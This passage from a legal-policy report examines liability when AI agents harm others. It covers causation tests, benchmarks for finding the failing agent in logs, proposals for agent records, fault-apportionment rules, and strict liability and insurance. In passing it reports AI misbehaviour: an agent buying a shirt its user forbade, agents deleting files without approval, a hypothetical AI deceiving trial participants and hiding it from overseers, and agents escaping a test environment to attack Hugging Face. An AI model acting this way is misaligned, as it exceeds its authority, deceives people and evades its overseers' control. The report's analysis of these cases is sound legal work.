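Changing D from 1 to 0 makes no difference on its own, because E and F still add up to 2. But Halpern and Pearl also allow changes to other facts, within limits. One limit is that the harm must still happen if D acts as it really did. If E is 0, the total is 2 with D's order and 1 without it. The backlog now depends on D, so D's order is a cause. (A later version of the definition allows no such changes to other facts. It treats D's and E's orders as a cause together, and each order as part of that cause.)

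Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure called the degree of responsibility, which equals

1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the harm depends on the act. For D, k is 1, so its degree is 1/2. For A and B, k is 0, so each has a degree of 1. The degrees need not add up to 1, so they cannot serve directly as shares of the loss.

These tests can identify many causes. Suppose the hotel website in the earlier example crashes when more than 5,000 fans' agents connect at once, and 10,000 do. Each of the 10,000 agents is a cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1/5,000. This result is logically sound, but a court would need other requirements, such as carelessness and foreseeability, to decide who should pay.

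### When the order of events matters

Suppose two firms' agents clean up the same online storage. One deletes a customer's folder at 02:00, and the other sends the same command at 02:01 but finds nothing to delete. The but-for test again identifies no cause, because either command alone would have destroyed the folder.

Under Halpern and Pearl's account, a court can hold fixed the fact that the second command found nothing. On that assumption, the folder would have survived without the first command, so the first command is the cause. Wright's test gives the same answer, because by 02:01 there was no folder for the second command to delete.

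The answer depends on the order of events one minute apart, so if one firm's clock is two minutes slow, the logs will point to the wrong agent. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, notes that people in computing have argued for decades about how to put events from several sources in the right order.

Burgess would instead assign responsibility by the "Downstream Principle". An autonomous agent can refuse what others send it, so it is responsible for what it accepts and then does. If a language model gives an agent bad advice, the agent is responsible for following it, and the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility. This works for a chain of decisions, but a loop has no downstream end. A's agent accepted B's delays and B's agent accepted A's orders, so the principle points to both firms, as the but-for test does.

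All these tests require someone to work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. For a simple program, an expert can change the input and run it again. An AI agent may respond differently each time, so the expert can only estimate a probability. Suppose an expert simulates the night 100 times with a cap on A's agent, and the backlog still happens in 30 runs. That would suggest a 70% chance that the cap would have protected C, which is enough if C only has to show that this was more likely than not. But the expert would need working copies of both firms' agents as they were that night.

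### Finding the failing agent in the logs

Developers have a similar problem when a team of AI agents fails at a task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find the source of a failure by reading the logs. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together to answer a question. Three experts recorded which agent was responsible for each failure and at which step it made the decisive mistake.

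A mistake was decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, which is a but-for test. If several mistakes qualified, the earliest counted. Under the same rule, A's first order for 100 extra cases would be the decisive mistake in the spiral because it came first. Choosing the earliest mistake may help developers decide where to start repairs, but it is not a good reason to make A pay.

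The researchers gave a model the whole log at once, showed it the log one step at a time, or had it repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the mistake. The best method for finding the agent was right in 53.5% of cases. A different method was best for finding the step, and it was right in 14.2%. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step fell to almost zero.

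The methods did better at showing which agent failed most often across many cases. This helps a developer decide what to fix, but a court has to decide what happened in one case.

Those experiments mainly used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Researchers reported much better results in 2026.

| Experiment | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | Agents' outputs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
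| Chen and colleagues (2026) | Agents' outputs | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | Full logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | Full logs, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues (2026) | Record of each agent's steps | 81.0% | 63.3% |

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with full logs, including the instructions and messages each agent received. In its best method, an AI system searched the logs, reran the agents from a suspect step and checked whether a change would have prevented the failure. The paper tested models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so current models may do better.

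*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that removes irrelevant details from the log before a model reads it. The paper reports that this method found the agent in 72.3% of cases and the step in 50.0%. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) achieved the highest scores with a specialised model trained to consider each step alongside the surrounding steps and the role of the agent that took it. On the same failures, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the agent in 54.3% of cases and the step in 32.7%.

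These scores are not directly comparable because the researchers used different failures. Jiang and colleagues took theirs from TracerTraj, a collection that uses automated methods, including planting errors, to produce failures with known answers. A planted error has a definite location, but nobody planted one in the spiral. On Who&When, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best accuracy so far in identifying the step, but all the methods it compares are much worse at this than at identifying the agent.

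Even a tool with 81% accuracy picks the wrong agent in almost one in five failures. An investigator could use it to decide where to look first, but its output would be weak evidence on its own.

### Experts disagree too

An accuracy score assumes that each failure has one right answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently examined 289 logs. In up to about 60% of cases, they disagreed about which steps caused the failure. Sometimes they had different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. For example, one expert thought the agents should have searched the web first, while another thought they could start by writing code.

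According to In and colleagues, earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they are by marking reasonable answers as wrong. When the researchers asked models several times, the answers covered many of the experts' different views. This is good news for developers but a problem for courts, because experts for A and B could each give an honest, well-reasoned account that blames the other firm's agent.

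Some disagreements are about duties more than causes. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the first agent is responsible because its mistake came earlier. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker failed. Their rule works when one developer has given each agent a job, but nobody had given A's or B's agent the job of checking the other.

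Most of this research looks for a single agent and a single step. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers could extend the usual method to failures with several interacting causes. *SIRCA* (2026) begins to do this with 50 telecommunications network logs, some of which may have more than one root cause. To be scored on Who&When, the same method had to output just one root cause.

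### Why one firm's logs are easier to use

The Hugging Face incident shows how much investigators can reconstruct when one company ran all the agents. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR's investigation found that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents carried out the attack. Hugging Face, which had only its own records, could not tell whose agents they were until OpenAI came forward.

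The experiments also suggest that missing records make failures harder to trace. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system from the logs, accuracy fell from 66% to 54% for finding the agent and from 30% to 17% for finding the step. They also concluded that developers could not reliably explain at least 21% of the Who&When failures from the agents' outputs alone.

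That experiment removed information from the logs of a single system. Tracing the cause could be even harder when the logs are split between rival firms. A's log would show that A placed a larger order after a late delivery, but not that its earlier order had caused the delay. B's log would show that B delivered late after receiving a larger order, but not that its own earlier delay had prompted that order. Read alone, each log would suggest that the firm that kept it had acted sensibly and that the other firm was difficult to deal with.

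A developer investigating its own system can also rerun it and question the people who built it. Firm A cannot rerun Firm B's agent, and each firm has reason to hold back records that might show it was careless. A court can order both firms to produce their logs, but it can't recover records that nobody kept.

Investigators may not be able to link different firms' records, even if the records are honest and complete. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The agent's provider has a record of the instruction, the retailer has the order, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction. The firms may also use different labels for the same customer or agent.

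Sometimes a firm doesn't know which agents worked for it. Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes systems in which one agent divides up a job and, while the job is under way, chooses other companies' agents to do the parts, so no person picks the combination. If the victim cannot identify an agent, it is in a similar position to the owner of a satellite hit by untracked debris.

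In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose drawing a causal graph of the people, firms and AI systems involved, which courts could use to divide responsibility among developers, operators and users. The graph could represent the loop between A and B, but whoever drew it would need both firms' records.

### Records at every handoff

Srinivasan argues that regulators should require a record every time one agent passes work to another. The record would show which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. Each agent would also need an identity that others can verify, because without one a victim would not know whom to sue, even with a perfect log of the agent's actions.

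Luitel describes how this could work for the shirt. Before the agent starts, its provider creates a digitally signed record that links the shopper's account, the agent and the task. The record includes limits, such as no purchases, which the shopper approves. A random reference number for the task travels with every request. At checkout, the retailer looks up the limits and refuses the sale. Every company stores the reference number with its records, so an investigator can later combine the companies' records.

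This design would need a change for the restocking spiral, because A's and B's agents were not working on the same task. Each message would have to cite the one that prompted it. A's order for 120 cases would cite the delay notice that prompted it, and that notice would cite A's earlier order for 100 cases. An investigator could then trace the last order, for about 3,800 cases, back through 20 delays and 20 earlier orders. The agents could also have followed these references and stopped once they detected a loop.

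Parts of this system already exist. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the limits a user approved but does not specify how long companies must keep those records. Srinivasan reports that OpenTelemetry, a project that sets standards for how software is monitored, has published a common format for recording what agents do.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity as a research priority. Luitel reports that NIST is also considering, in a draft concept paper, how others could check what an agent is allowed to do, who gave it permission and what it did. The proposed first stage covers agents working inside organisations but not those from untrusted outside sources, though NIST may deal with public-facing agents later. Starting there makes technical sense, but it postpones work on cases where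 strangers' agents interact, which is where victims most need the evidence.

### The AI AGENT Act

A bill in Congress would make some of these records compulsory. Senator Mark Warner introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), S. 5051, on 21 July, the day OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where it is pending. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

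The bill mainly concerns competition. It would let people use AI agents of their choice to shop or manage their accounts on large online platforms. In return, the agents would have to keep real-time records of what they do for their users. Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission. NIST would identify or develop standards for verifying agents' identities and keeping auditable records.

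In the discussion draft that Senator Warner's office (2026) published in June, the duty to keep records covered only agents that act for users on platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. It probably would not cover A's agent, which ordered from ordinary suppliers. The draft also gave only the user a right to see the records, so C could not have used it to request A's.

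Under the draft, an agent could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, and the second agent would have the same duties, including keeping records. This would help with a chain of agents working for one shopper, but not with the spiral, because A's and B's agents never acted for each other.

Luitel notes that the bill as introduced does not expressly require records that connect across companies. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill has no rule for dividing losses when an agent acts without authority. The bill would therefore improve the evidence in disputes between a shopper and an agent's provider but do little for bystanders.

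### Privacy, cost and tampering

Detailed records can expose people as well as protect them. A log of everything a personal agent does could reveal its user's illnesses, debts and friendships. Luitel suggests that task references should contain no names or account numbers, expire quickly and be visible only to the companies involved.

Under the June draft, users could also have their agents' records deleted. That is reasonable for a shopper, but if the same rule applied to A, A could have the whole night's records deleted before C found out whose agents were involved. A better rule would require businesses to keep the records for a fixed period and to stop deleting any once they know of a serious loss. They would not have to make the records public. B's logs might reveal what A's competitors order, for example, so a court could have a neutral expert examine them.

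Storage should not cost much. If A's agent handled 10,000 messages a night and a full record of each took 50 kilobytes, a year's records would come to about 180 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Making different firms' systems use the same identifiers would cost more, and small firms might struggle to do it.

Reading the records also takes a lot of time. For Who&When, three experts spent about 84 hours on 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. C could justify far more work than that to recover $200,000, but the buyer of a $30 shirt could not. Automated tools are therefore most valuable for small claims, even if they sometimes pick the wrong agent.

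Tampering is easier to detect than to prevent. A firm can give each record a digital fingerprint, calculated from the record's contents and the previous record's fingerprint. If someone later alters a record, the fingerprints no longer match. The firm could still hide the change by recalculating the whole series, so it should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its insurer.

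Fingerprints cannot show that a record was true or complete when the firm made it. Records kept on both sides of each handoff provide a further check. If A's agent digitally signs its orders, B cannot forge one, so a signed order that appears only in B's log would show that A's log is incomplete.

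## How is the loss divided when several parties contributed?

Complete, signed logs would show what each agent did on the night of the spiral. If A, the wholesaler, and B, the haulier, were both careless, a court would still have to decide how much of the loss each should bear.

Suppose a court finds A 70% at fault, B 30% and C, the pharmacy, blameless. Suppose it also allows claims for purely financial loss. As before, A lost $60,000, B $40,000 and C $200,000.

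### What C can collect

Under joint and several liability, C may collect its full $200,000 from either firm. If A pays, it recovers $60,000 from B, and if B pays, it recovers $140,000 from A. Either way, A bears $140,000 and B bears $60,000, as long as both can pay.

The choice of rule matters when one defendant can't pay. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim bears any share that goes unpaid. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise in which only a defendant with at least 51% of the fault can be liable for the whole loss.

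| Rule | C receives if both can pay | If B is bankrupt | If A is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Proportionate liability | $200,000 | $140,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint liability only at 51% fault or more | $200,000 | $200,000 | $60,000 |

Joint and several liability might make B pay for a loss that was mostly A's fault. The 51% rule spares B, but it protects C only if the firm more at fault can pay. It would protect victims even less when many firms' agents contributed. If five firms were each 20% at fault, none would reach the threshold, and C would bear the share of any firm that went bankrupt.

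When three or more firms are liable and one cannot pay, American courts and statutes usually divide its share among the others in proportion to fault. In a 1983 California case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the court raised the solvent defendants' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80% instead of splitting the shortfall equally.

Laws that cover AI differ in how they divide the loss. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes firms jointly and severally liable for damage they are both liable for, though C, as a business, cannot claim under it. A Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 divides liability between the developers and deployers of automated decision systems according to their relative fault, but only in discrimination cases.

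### What A and B can recover from each other

If the loss is divided in proportion to fault, each firm recovers the share of its own loss that matches the other's fault. B recovers 70% of its $40,000 loss from A, or $28,000. A recovers 30% of its $60,000 loss from B, or $18,000. After these payments, A bears $70,000 of their joint $100,000 loss and B bears $30,000.

In many American states, a party that was mostly at fault recovers nothing. A would then lose its $18,000 claim but still owe B $28,000, so A would bear $88,000 and B $12,000. An older and stricter rule, contributory negligence, bars a claim by anyone who was at fault at all. Neither firm could then recover anything, so A would bear its own loss of $60,000 and B its own loss of $40,000.

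A bar makes small differences in fault expensive. If the court put A's fault at 49% and B's at 51%, B would be barred and A would bear $29,400. If it reversed those percentages, A would be barred and would bear $80,400. The two-point increase in A's fault would cost A $51,000, compared with $2,000 under proportional sharing. A bar is a poor rule for disputes between AI agents because experts who study the same logs often disagree about which step caused a failure.

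The bar does give A more reason to be careful. In the earlier example, a cap on A's orders costs $8,000 a year and removes a 10% yearly chance of a spiral. Under proportional sharing, the cap saves A an expected $7,000 a year of the operators' losses, which is less than it costs. Under the bar, it saves A $8,800, which is more. But if A also expects to owe C $140,000 after a spiral, the cap saves A another $14,000 a year, and A will buy it under either rule. In this example, whether C can claim therefore matters more for safety than how the operators share their own losses.

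### What the law of the sea does

Shipping law has dealt with the same problem for much longer than space law. The main treaty is the Brussels Collision Convention of 1910, reprinted by the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide as *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law* (1910). If only one ship was at fault, it pays for the loss. If both were, they share the loss according to their degrees of fault, or equally if those degrees can't be established.

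If the collision was an accident, or its cause remains in doubt, each side bears its own loss. A document of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives records that some countries had previously halved the damage when the cause was doubtful, while others had divided it according to the value of each ship.

| Rule between A and B | A bears | B bears |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by fault, 70:30 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
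| A party mostly at fault recovers nothing | $88,000 | $12,000 |
| Any fault bars recovery | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Brussels Convention, cause unknown | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Brussels Convention, both at fault but shares unclear | $50,000 | $50,000 |

A court can split the loss equally only after finding that both ships were at fault, and that fault must be proved because the collision convention abolished all legal presumptions of fault for collisions. The maritime rule does fill a gap in the space treaty, since Article IV of the Liability Convention splits equally only what two States owe a third.

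The Brussels Convention also applies the same rules when ships never touch, such as when one turns the wrong way and forces another onto rocks. A rule for AI agents would need similar wording, because agents like A's and B's harm each other through a series of reactions, with no single moment of impact.

The Brussels Convention protects bystanders less than the space treaty does. Ships at fault are jointly and severally liable to third parties for death and injury, but for lost cargo and other property each ship owes only its own share. If a similar rule covered C's financial loss, C could collect $140,000 from A and $60,000 from B, and would lose B's $60,000 if B went bankrupt. Cargo owners' opposition to this limit helps explain why the US Senate never ratified the Convention.

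### Why American courts gave up the equal split

For 120 years, American courts divided the loss from a maritime collision equally whenever both sides were at fault, however unequal their fault. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *United States v. Reliable Transfer Co., Inc.* (1975). One night in December 1968, the tanker *Mary A. Whalen* ran aground outside New York Harbor. The Coast Guard had failed to keep a breakwater light working, and the captain had turned without knowing where he was or using any of his equipment to check. The trial judge put 75% of the fault on the ship and 25% on the Coast Guard, but the old rule made each bear half the damage.

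The Supreme Court replaced the equal split with division in proportion to fault, but kept the equal split for cases where the parties are equally at fault or nobody can fairly measure their relative fault. Defenders of the old rule argued that it was simple and encouraged settlements. The Court replied that other maritime nations had compared fault without serious problems, and that a fair rule should also lead to fair settlements.

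An equal split can be unfair. In the spiral, B would have to pay A $10,000 for them to each bear $50,000 of the loss, although A was more at fault. Under proportional sharing, A pays B $10,000. An equal split is still useful as a last resort between careless firms whose records are too poor to compare their fault, which may often be the case with AI agents.

### Where the percentages come from

The High Court has said that under English law, a court that finds both ships at fault in a collision considers how blameworthy each ship's faults were and their "causative potency", or how much they contributed. A fault can contribute to the collision, to the amount of damage, or to both, according to a judgment in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime cases. A ship that sails too fast may be no more likely to hit another but may do far more damage if it does.

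In 2015, *Ever Smart* strayed onto the wrong side of the channel while leaving a port and collided with *Alexandra 1*, which was waiting outside for a pilot. The High Court first held *Ever Smart* 80% liable and *Alexandra 1* 20% liable, believing that the rule for crossing ships did not apply. The UK Supreme Court ruled that it did, so *Alexandra 1* should have given way. In *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited* (2022), the trial judge, advised by expert mariners, found that *Alexandra 1* should have turned at least 13 minutes before the collision, and changed the split to 70% for *Ever Smart* and 30% for *Alexandra 1*.

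*Alexandra 1* still bore only 30% of the liability. Breaking a right-of-way rule doesn't decide the whole case, since the other party may have behaved worse. If a future rule required hauliers to cap their agents, breaking it would count against B but might not outweigh A's carelessness.

English courts also usually treat the ship that creates a dangerous situation as more at fault than the one that reacts badly to it. This principle helps little with a feedback loop, where each agent keeps creating problems for the other. A court could more sensibly compare what each firm knew beforehand and how much it would have cost to add the cap it lacked. Firm A might bear 70% of the loss if its staff had seen a smaller spiral the month before and changed nothing.

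When a developer and an operator share the blame, a contract between them may settle who finally pays. Strangers such as A and B have no such contract, so a court has to decide how much each pays.

### When only one of several parties did it

C can identify two firms whose agents both contributed to its loss, but other victims may know only that one of several careless parties harmed them. The classic case is *Summers v. Tice* (1948), decided by the Supreme Court of California, in which two men hunting quail both fired towards their companion. One pellet hit him in the eye, and nobody could tell whose gun it came from.

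Normally, a claimant who cannot show which defendant caused the injury loses against both. The court instead shifted the burden of proof, making each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that he had not caused it. Both had been negligent, and the court thought it unfair for both to escape liability because their victim could not tell which of them had injured him.

Suppose two firms' agents can delete files in a customer's online storage, and both firms carelessly let them do so without approval. A folder disappears, and no record shows which agent deleted it. The *Summers* rule fits well here, and it gives each firm a reason to keep good logs, since a log may be the firm's only way to show that its agent didn't delete the folder.

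The rule has two limits that matter for AI agents. The customer must first prove that both firms were careless, so the rule makes it easier to prove causation but not fault. Every party that might have caused the harm must also be in the case. Hugging Face could not have used the rule before OpenAI came forward, because the intruding agent might have belonged to almost anyone.

The Supreme Court of California relaxed the second requirement in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a drug to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and after so many years she could not identify the one that had supplied her mother. Only five of them were before the court, so the real supplier might well have been absent.

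The court voted four to three to let her sue makers that together had a "substantial share" of the market. Each would pay a part of the damages equal to its market share, unless it showed that it could not have made the drug her mother took. A company with 40% of the market would owe $80,000 of a $200,000 loss. The dissenting judges objected that a company might have to pay even though it had probably played no part in the injury.

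The majority answered that, over many claims, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own product had caused. That depends on there being many similar victims and interchangeable products. A comparable case might be one where 20 firms host identical copies of one AI model, a defect in the model destroys many customers' data, and no one can tell which firm served which customer.

Most agents are less alike, because two firms may build on the same model but give their agents different instructions, tools and permissions. A popular agent that asks before deleting anything may cause less harm than an obscure one that never asks, so market share would be a bad measure of risk. There would also not be enough similar claims from a single spiral for errors to even out.

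### The Shapley value

If a court knows which agents contributed to the harm, it could try to calculate how much each one contributed. One method is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. An agent's Shapley value is the harm it adds when the agents join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining.

Suppose agent P publishes a customer's password by mistake, and agents Q and R each use it to cancel all the customer's orders. The harm occurs only if P and at least one of Q and R act. The three agents can join the group in six possible sequences.

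| Order of joining | Party that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| P, Q, R | Q |
| P, R, Q | R |
| Q, P, R | P |
| Q, R, P | P |
| R, P, Q | P |
| R, Q, P | P |

For harm that either happens in full or not at all, the calculation is

share = orders in which the party completes the harm ÷ all possible orders

P's share is 4/6, or 2/3, and Q's and R's are 1/6 each. If the customer lost $90,000, P's operator would pay $60,000 and the other two $15,000 each. The shares always add up to the whole loss, unlike the degrees of responsibility that Chockler and Halpern proposed for questions of causation.

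But a party can have a large causal share without being at fault. Suppose P's operator took every reasonable precaution and a skilled criminal tricked its agent, while the operators of Q and R carelessly let their agents act on a stranger's password. P's causal share is still 2/3. A court could correct for this by treating P's act as part of the background and calculating shares only for the careless parties. Q and R would then each bear half the loss, or $45,000.

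The division also depends on which parties the court counts. In the restocking spiral, both agents were necessary for the backlog, so A and B each have a causal share of one half, regardless of fault. If the court also counts the developer of B's agent, whose design was equally necessary, each of the three has a share of one third. A's share of C's loss would then fall from $100,000 to about $66,667, although A had done nothing differently.

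The calculation also requires knowing what would have happened with every combination of parties. Ten agents have 1,024 combinations, counting the one with no agents, and an investigator would have to simulate many of them more than once because agents do not always respond the same way. For these reasons, the Shapley value seems most useful as evidence of causative potency, which a court would weigh together with blameworthiness.

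### When one failure sets off the next

*Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Sethuraman, 2024) shows that making the first party to fail in a cascade pay for all the losses can be very wasteful. In its model, firms form a chain and each spends money to make its own failure less likely. If one fails, every later firm fails too. When the largest losses are near the end of the chain, this rule can lead the early firms to spend more on prevention than the losses are worth.

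Every efficient rule in the model makes later firms bear some of the loss, because they might have failed anyway. In an invented example, failures by the first, second and third firms cause losses of $10,000, $20,000 and $70,000, and each later firm pays half of what it would owe if it had been the first to fail. If the first firm fails, the third pays $35,000, the second pays $27,500, and the first pays the remaining $37,500 instead of the full $100,000.

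This kind of rule would suit an exchange or a supply chain whose members can agree on shares in advance. It fits A and B less well, because they had no agreement, did not know the possible losses and were in a loop with no first or last firm. The model also does not take carelessness into account, since firms are liable however much they spent on prevention.

### How people move blame from an AI system

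In the United States, juries often set each party's percentage of fault. People sometimes blame an AI system itself, which cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that blame when jurors cannot assign it to the system. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four invented cases with a $100,000 loss. In one case, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deletes a neighbour's business data from the server they share.

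Participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the firm that deployed the AI system and the system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked participants to divide fault again without it. Finally, participants learned two rules for converting shares of fault into money and saw the amounts change as they adjusted the percentages.

About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. One participant assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the firm, 35% to the user and 15% to the system. After the system was removed, the same participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the firm and 45% to the user. Under a rule that reduces damages by the victim's share of fault, a victim with $100,000 in damages would then receive $75,000 instead of $90,000.

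The researchers call this "blame leakage". How common it was depends on how much of the AI system's blame the firm should have taken. If the firm should have taken all of it, some leaked to the victim or user in 73% of the 97 judgments that had blamed the system. If everyone's share should have grown in proportion, the figure is 27%. The lower figure is better evidence that people actively shift blame, because the higher one includes participants who only rescaled their earlier answers. Even the lower figure may include participants who changed their minds, since no comparison group repeated the task with the AI system still available to blame.

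The study did not test interactions between two AI systems, where blame could also shift from one operator to the other. Suppose a juror assigns 45% of the fault to A, 25% to A's agent, and 15% each to B and B's agent. If each operator takes on its own agent's share, A bears 70% and B bears 30%. If the juror instead removes the agents and rescales the operators' shares to total 100%, A bears 75% and B bears 25%, so A pays $10,000 more of C's loss.

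Participants seldom changed their findings to escape a harsh rule. After learning a rule with a sharp threshold, they moved fault across it in 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned only gradual rules. The four rules tested, taken together, produced a small shift of 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour, but none had a clear effect on its own. One participant lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the claim, without otherwise changing the explanation.

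These results are reassuring but tentative. For some of the rules, most participants did not start near the threshold. Joint and several liability matters most when a party is short of money, and participants didn't know whether any party was. All of them had university degrees, and they worked alone from one-paragraph stories, without witnesses, lawyers or other jurors.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. This would protect C if jurors moved blame from A to a bankrupt B, because C could still collect all its damages from A. It would not help if jurors moved blame to C because they decided that a pharmacy should keep more stock. Where a victim's own fault reduces its damages, each percentage point of blame moved to C would cost it $2,000.

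## What could replace or ease the proof of fault?

Before a court can divide the loss between A and B, C, the pharmacy, has to prove that at least one of them was careless. If both took reasonable care, C bears the whole $200,000. Lawmakers could change that by dropping the requirement of fault, by presuming part of what C must prove, or by making an insurer or a fund pay. None of these would help C unless the law also allowed claims for purely financial loss, which this section assumes it does.

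### Strict liability for developers

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues for strict liability for developers of frontier AI, the most capable systems, because they impose risks on other people without paying for them. Governments can tax carbon dioxide because they know roughly how much harm each tonne does, but nobody can calculate how much risk a particular decision at an AI lab adds. Harm from AI should also be easier to trace to its source than harm from climate change, so he thinks liability suits AI better than a tax.

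If A's restocking agent ran on a frontier model, C could claim compensation from the model's developer without showing that anyone should have capped the orders. The rule would not help C if both agents ran on small, ordinary models. The rule would improve safety for the losses that A and B cause each other only if one developer had supplied both agents.

Van der Merwe and his co-authors worry that strict liability might hold back innovation. Weil replies that it discourages a project only if the risks exceed the expected benefits. That is true only if the developer receives most of the benefits. Suppose an agent would earn its developer $1 million, give other people benefits worth $5 million and cause $2 million of harm. Society would gain $4 million from its release, but a strictly liable developer wouldn't release it because doing so would lose them $1 million.

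Weil proposes paying for such benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting developers leave victims with the cost of accidents. This is the better policy if governments can identify the useful projects. Like Shavell, he also values strict liability because it rewards the search for new precautions. That matters for frontier AI because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe.

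### Paying for near misses

Ordinary damages do little to deter a developer from risking a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it or stop the courts from working. Weil would therefore add punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse.

In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 people. The court finds that using the system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion on average, so the expected cost of that risk was

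0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and hesitate to award many times the victim's actual loss. Here the multiple would be 200. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. He accepts that the chance of a catastrophe would be very hard to estimate, but points out that regulators face the same problem and have to guess before anything has gone wrong.

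The spiral would probably not justify punitive damages, since a restocking agent ordering too much medicine does not suggest a catastrophe was close. The Hugging Face attack is a stronger candidate because the agents had escaped their test environment and could have done much more damage. Weil recognises that his scheme fails if disasters come without smaller accidents first.

### One party pays, and must be insured

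Under a rule called channelling, nuclear law in many countries lets victims of a reactor accident claim only against the plant's operator, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. Victims don't have to work out which of dozens of firms to sue, and only one firm needs insurance for the accident. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and limits their liability.

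In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes applying this model to frontier AI developers. They alone would be liable, up to a limit, for events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, but a developer could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage.

Compulsory insurance matters because a firm cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer has $50 million in assets and its system has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected loss is $10 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $500,000. If it had to insure against the whole loss, it would pay a premium of at least $10 million a year and could save money by making the system safer.

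Trout also expects the developers that get furthest ahead to be the ones that most underestimate the danger. If they had to buy insurance, the premium would be based on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of their own. Insurers might also oversee safety, as they do in nuclear power. Specialised engineers inspect nuclear plants for their insurers, and members of one nuclear insurance mutual must join an industry safety body. That body once got a company's top executives dismissed by telling the board and the regulator that the executives had ignored warnings.

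Weil rejects the nuclear model because the public bears any loss above the limit. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but no set of rules can do the same for frontier AI, so developers need to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, so a legal limit far above the developer's assets, backed by insurance, would get victims more money. He thinks raising the limit well beyond about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful.

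Trout has the better argument about compensation, since a victim cannot collect money that a developer does not have. Weil's argument is stronger on prevention, because if nobody knows how to make a system safe, perhaps the law should get developers to do less.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government insure losses too large for any private insurer and charge developers according to risk. It argues that developers would know more clearly which dangers to reduce under this scheme than under Weil's punitive damages, and that there would be fewer lawsuits. But the government would have to estimate the same uncertain risks to set its charges.

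### Whom to choose in a supply chain

The restocking spiral is far too small for Trout's scheme. If lawmakers extended channelling to everyday agents, they would have to choose whether to hold liable the firm that trained the model, the firm that turned it into an agent or the firm that ran it, and the spiral might involve two of each.

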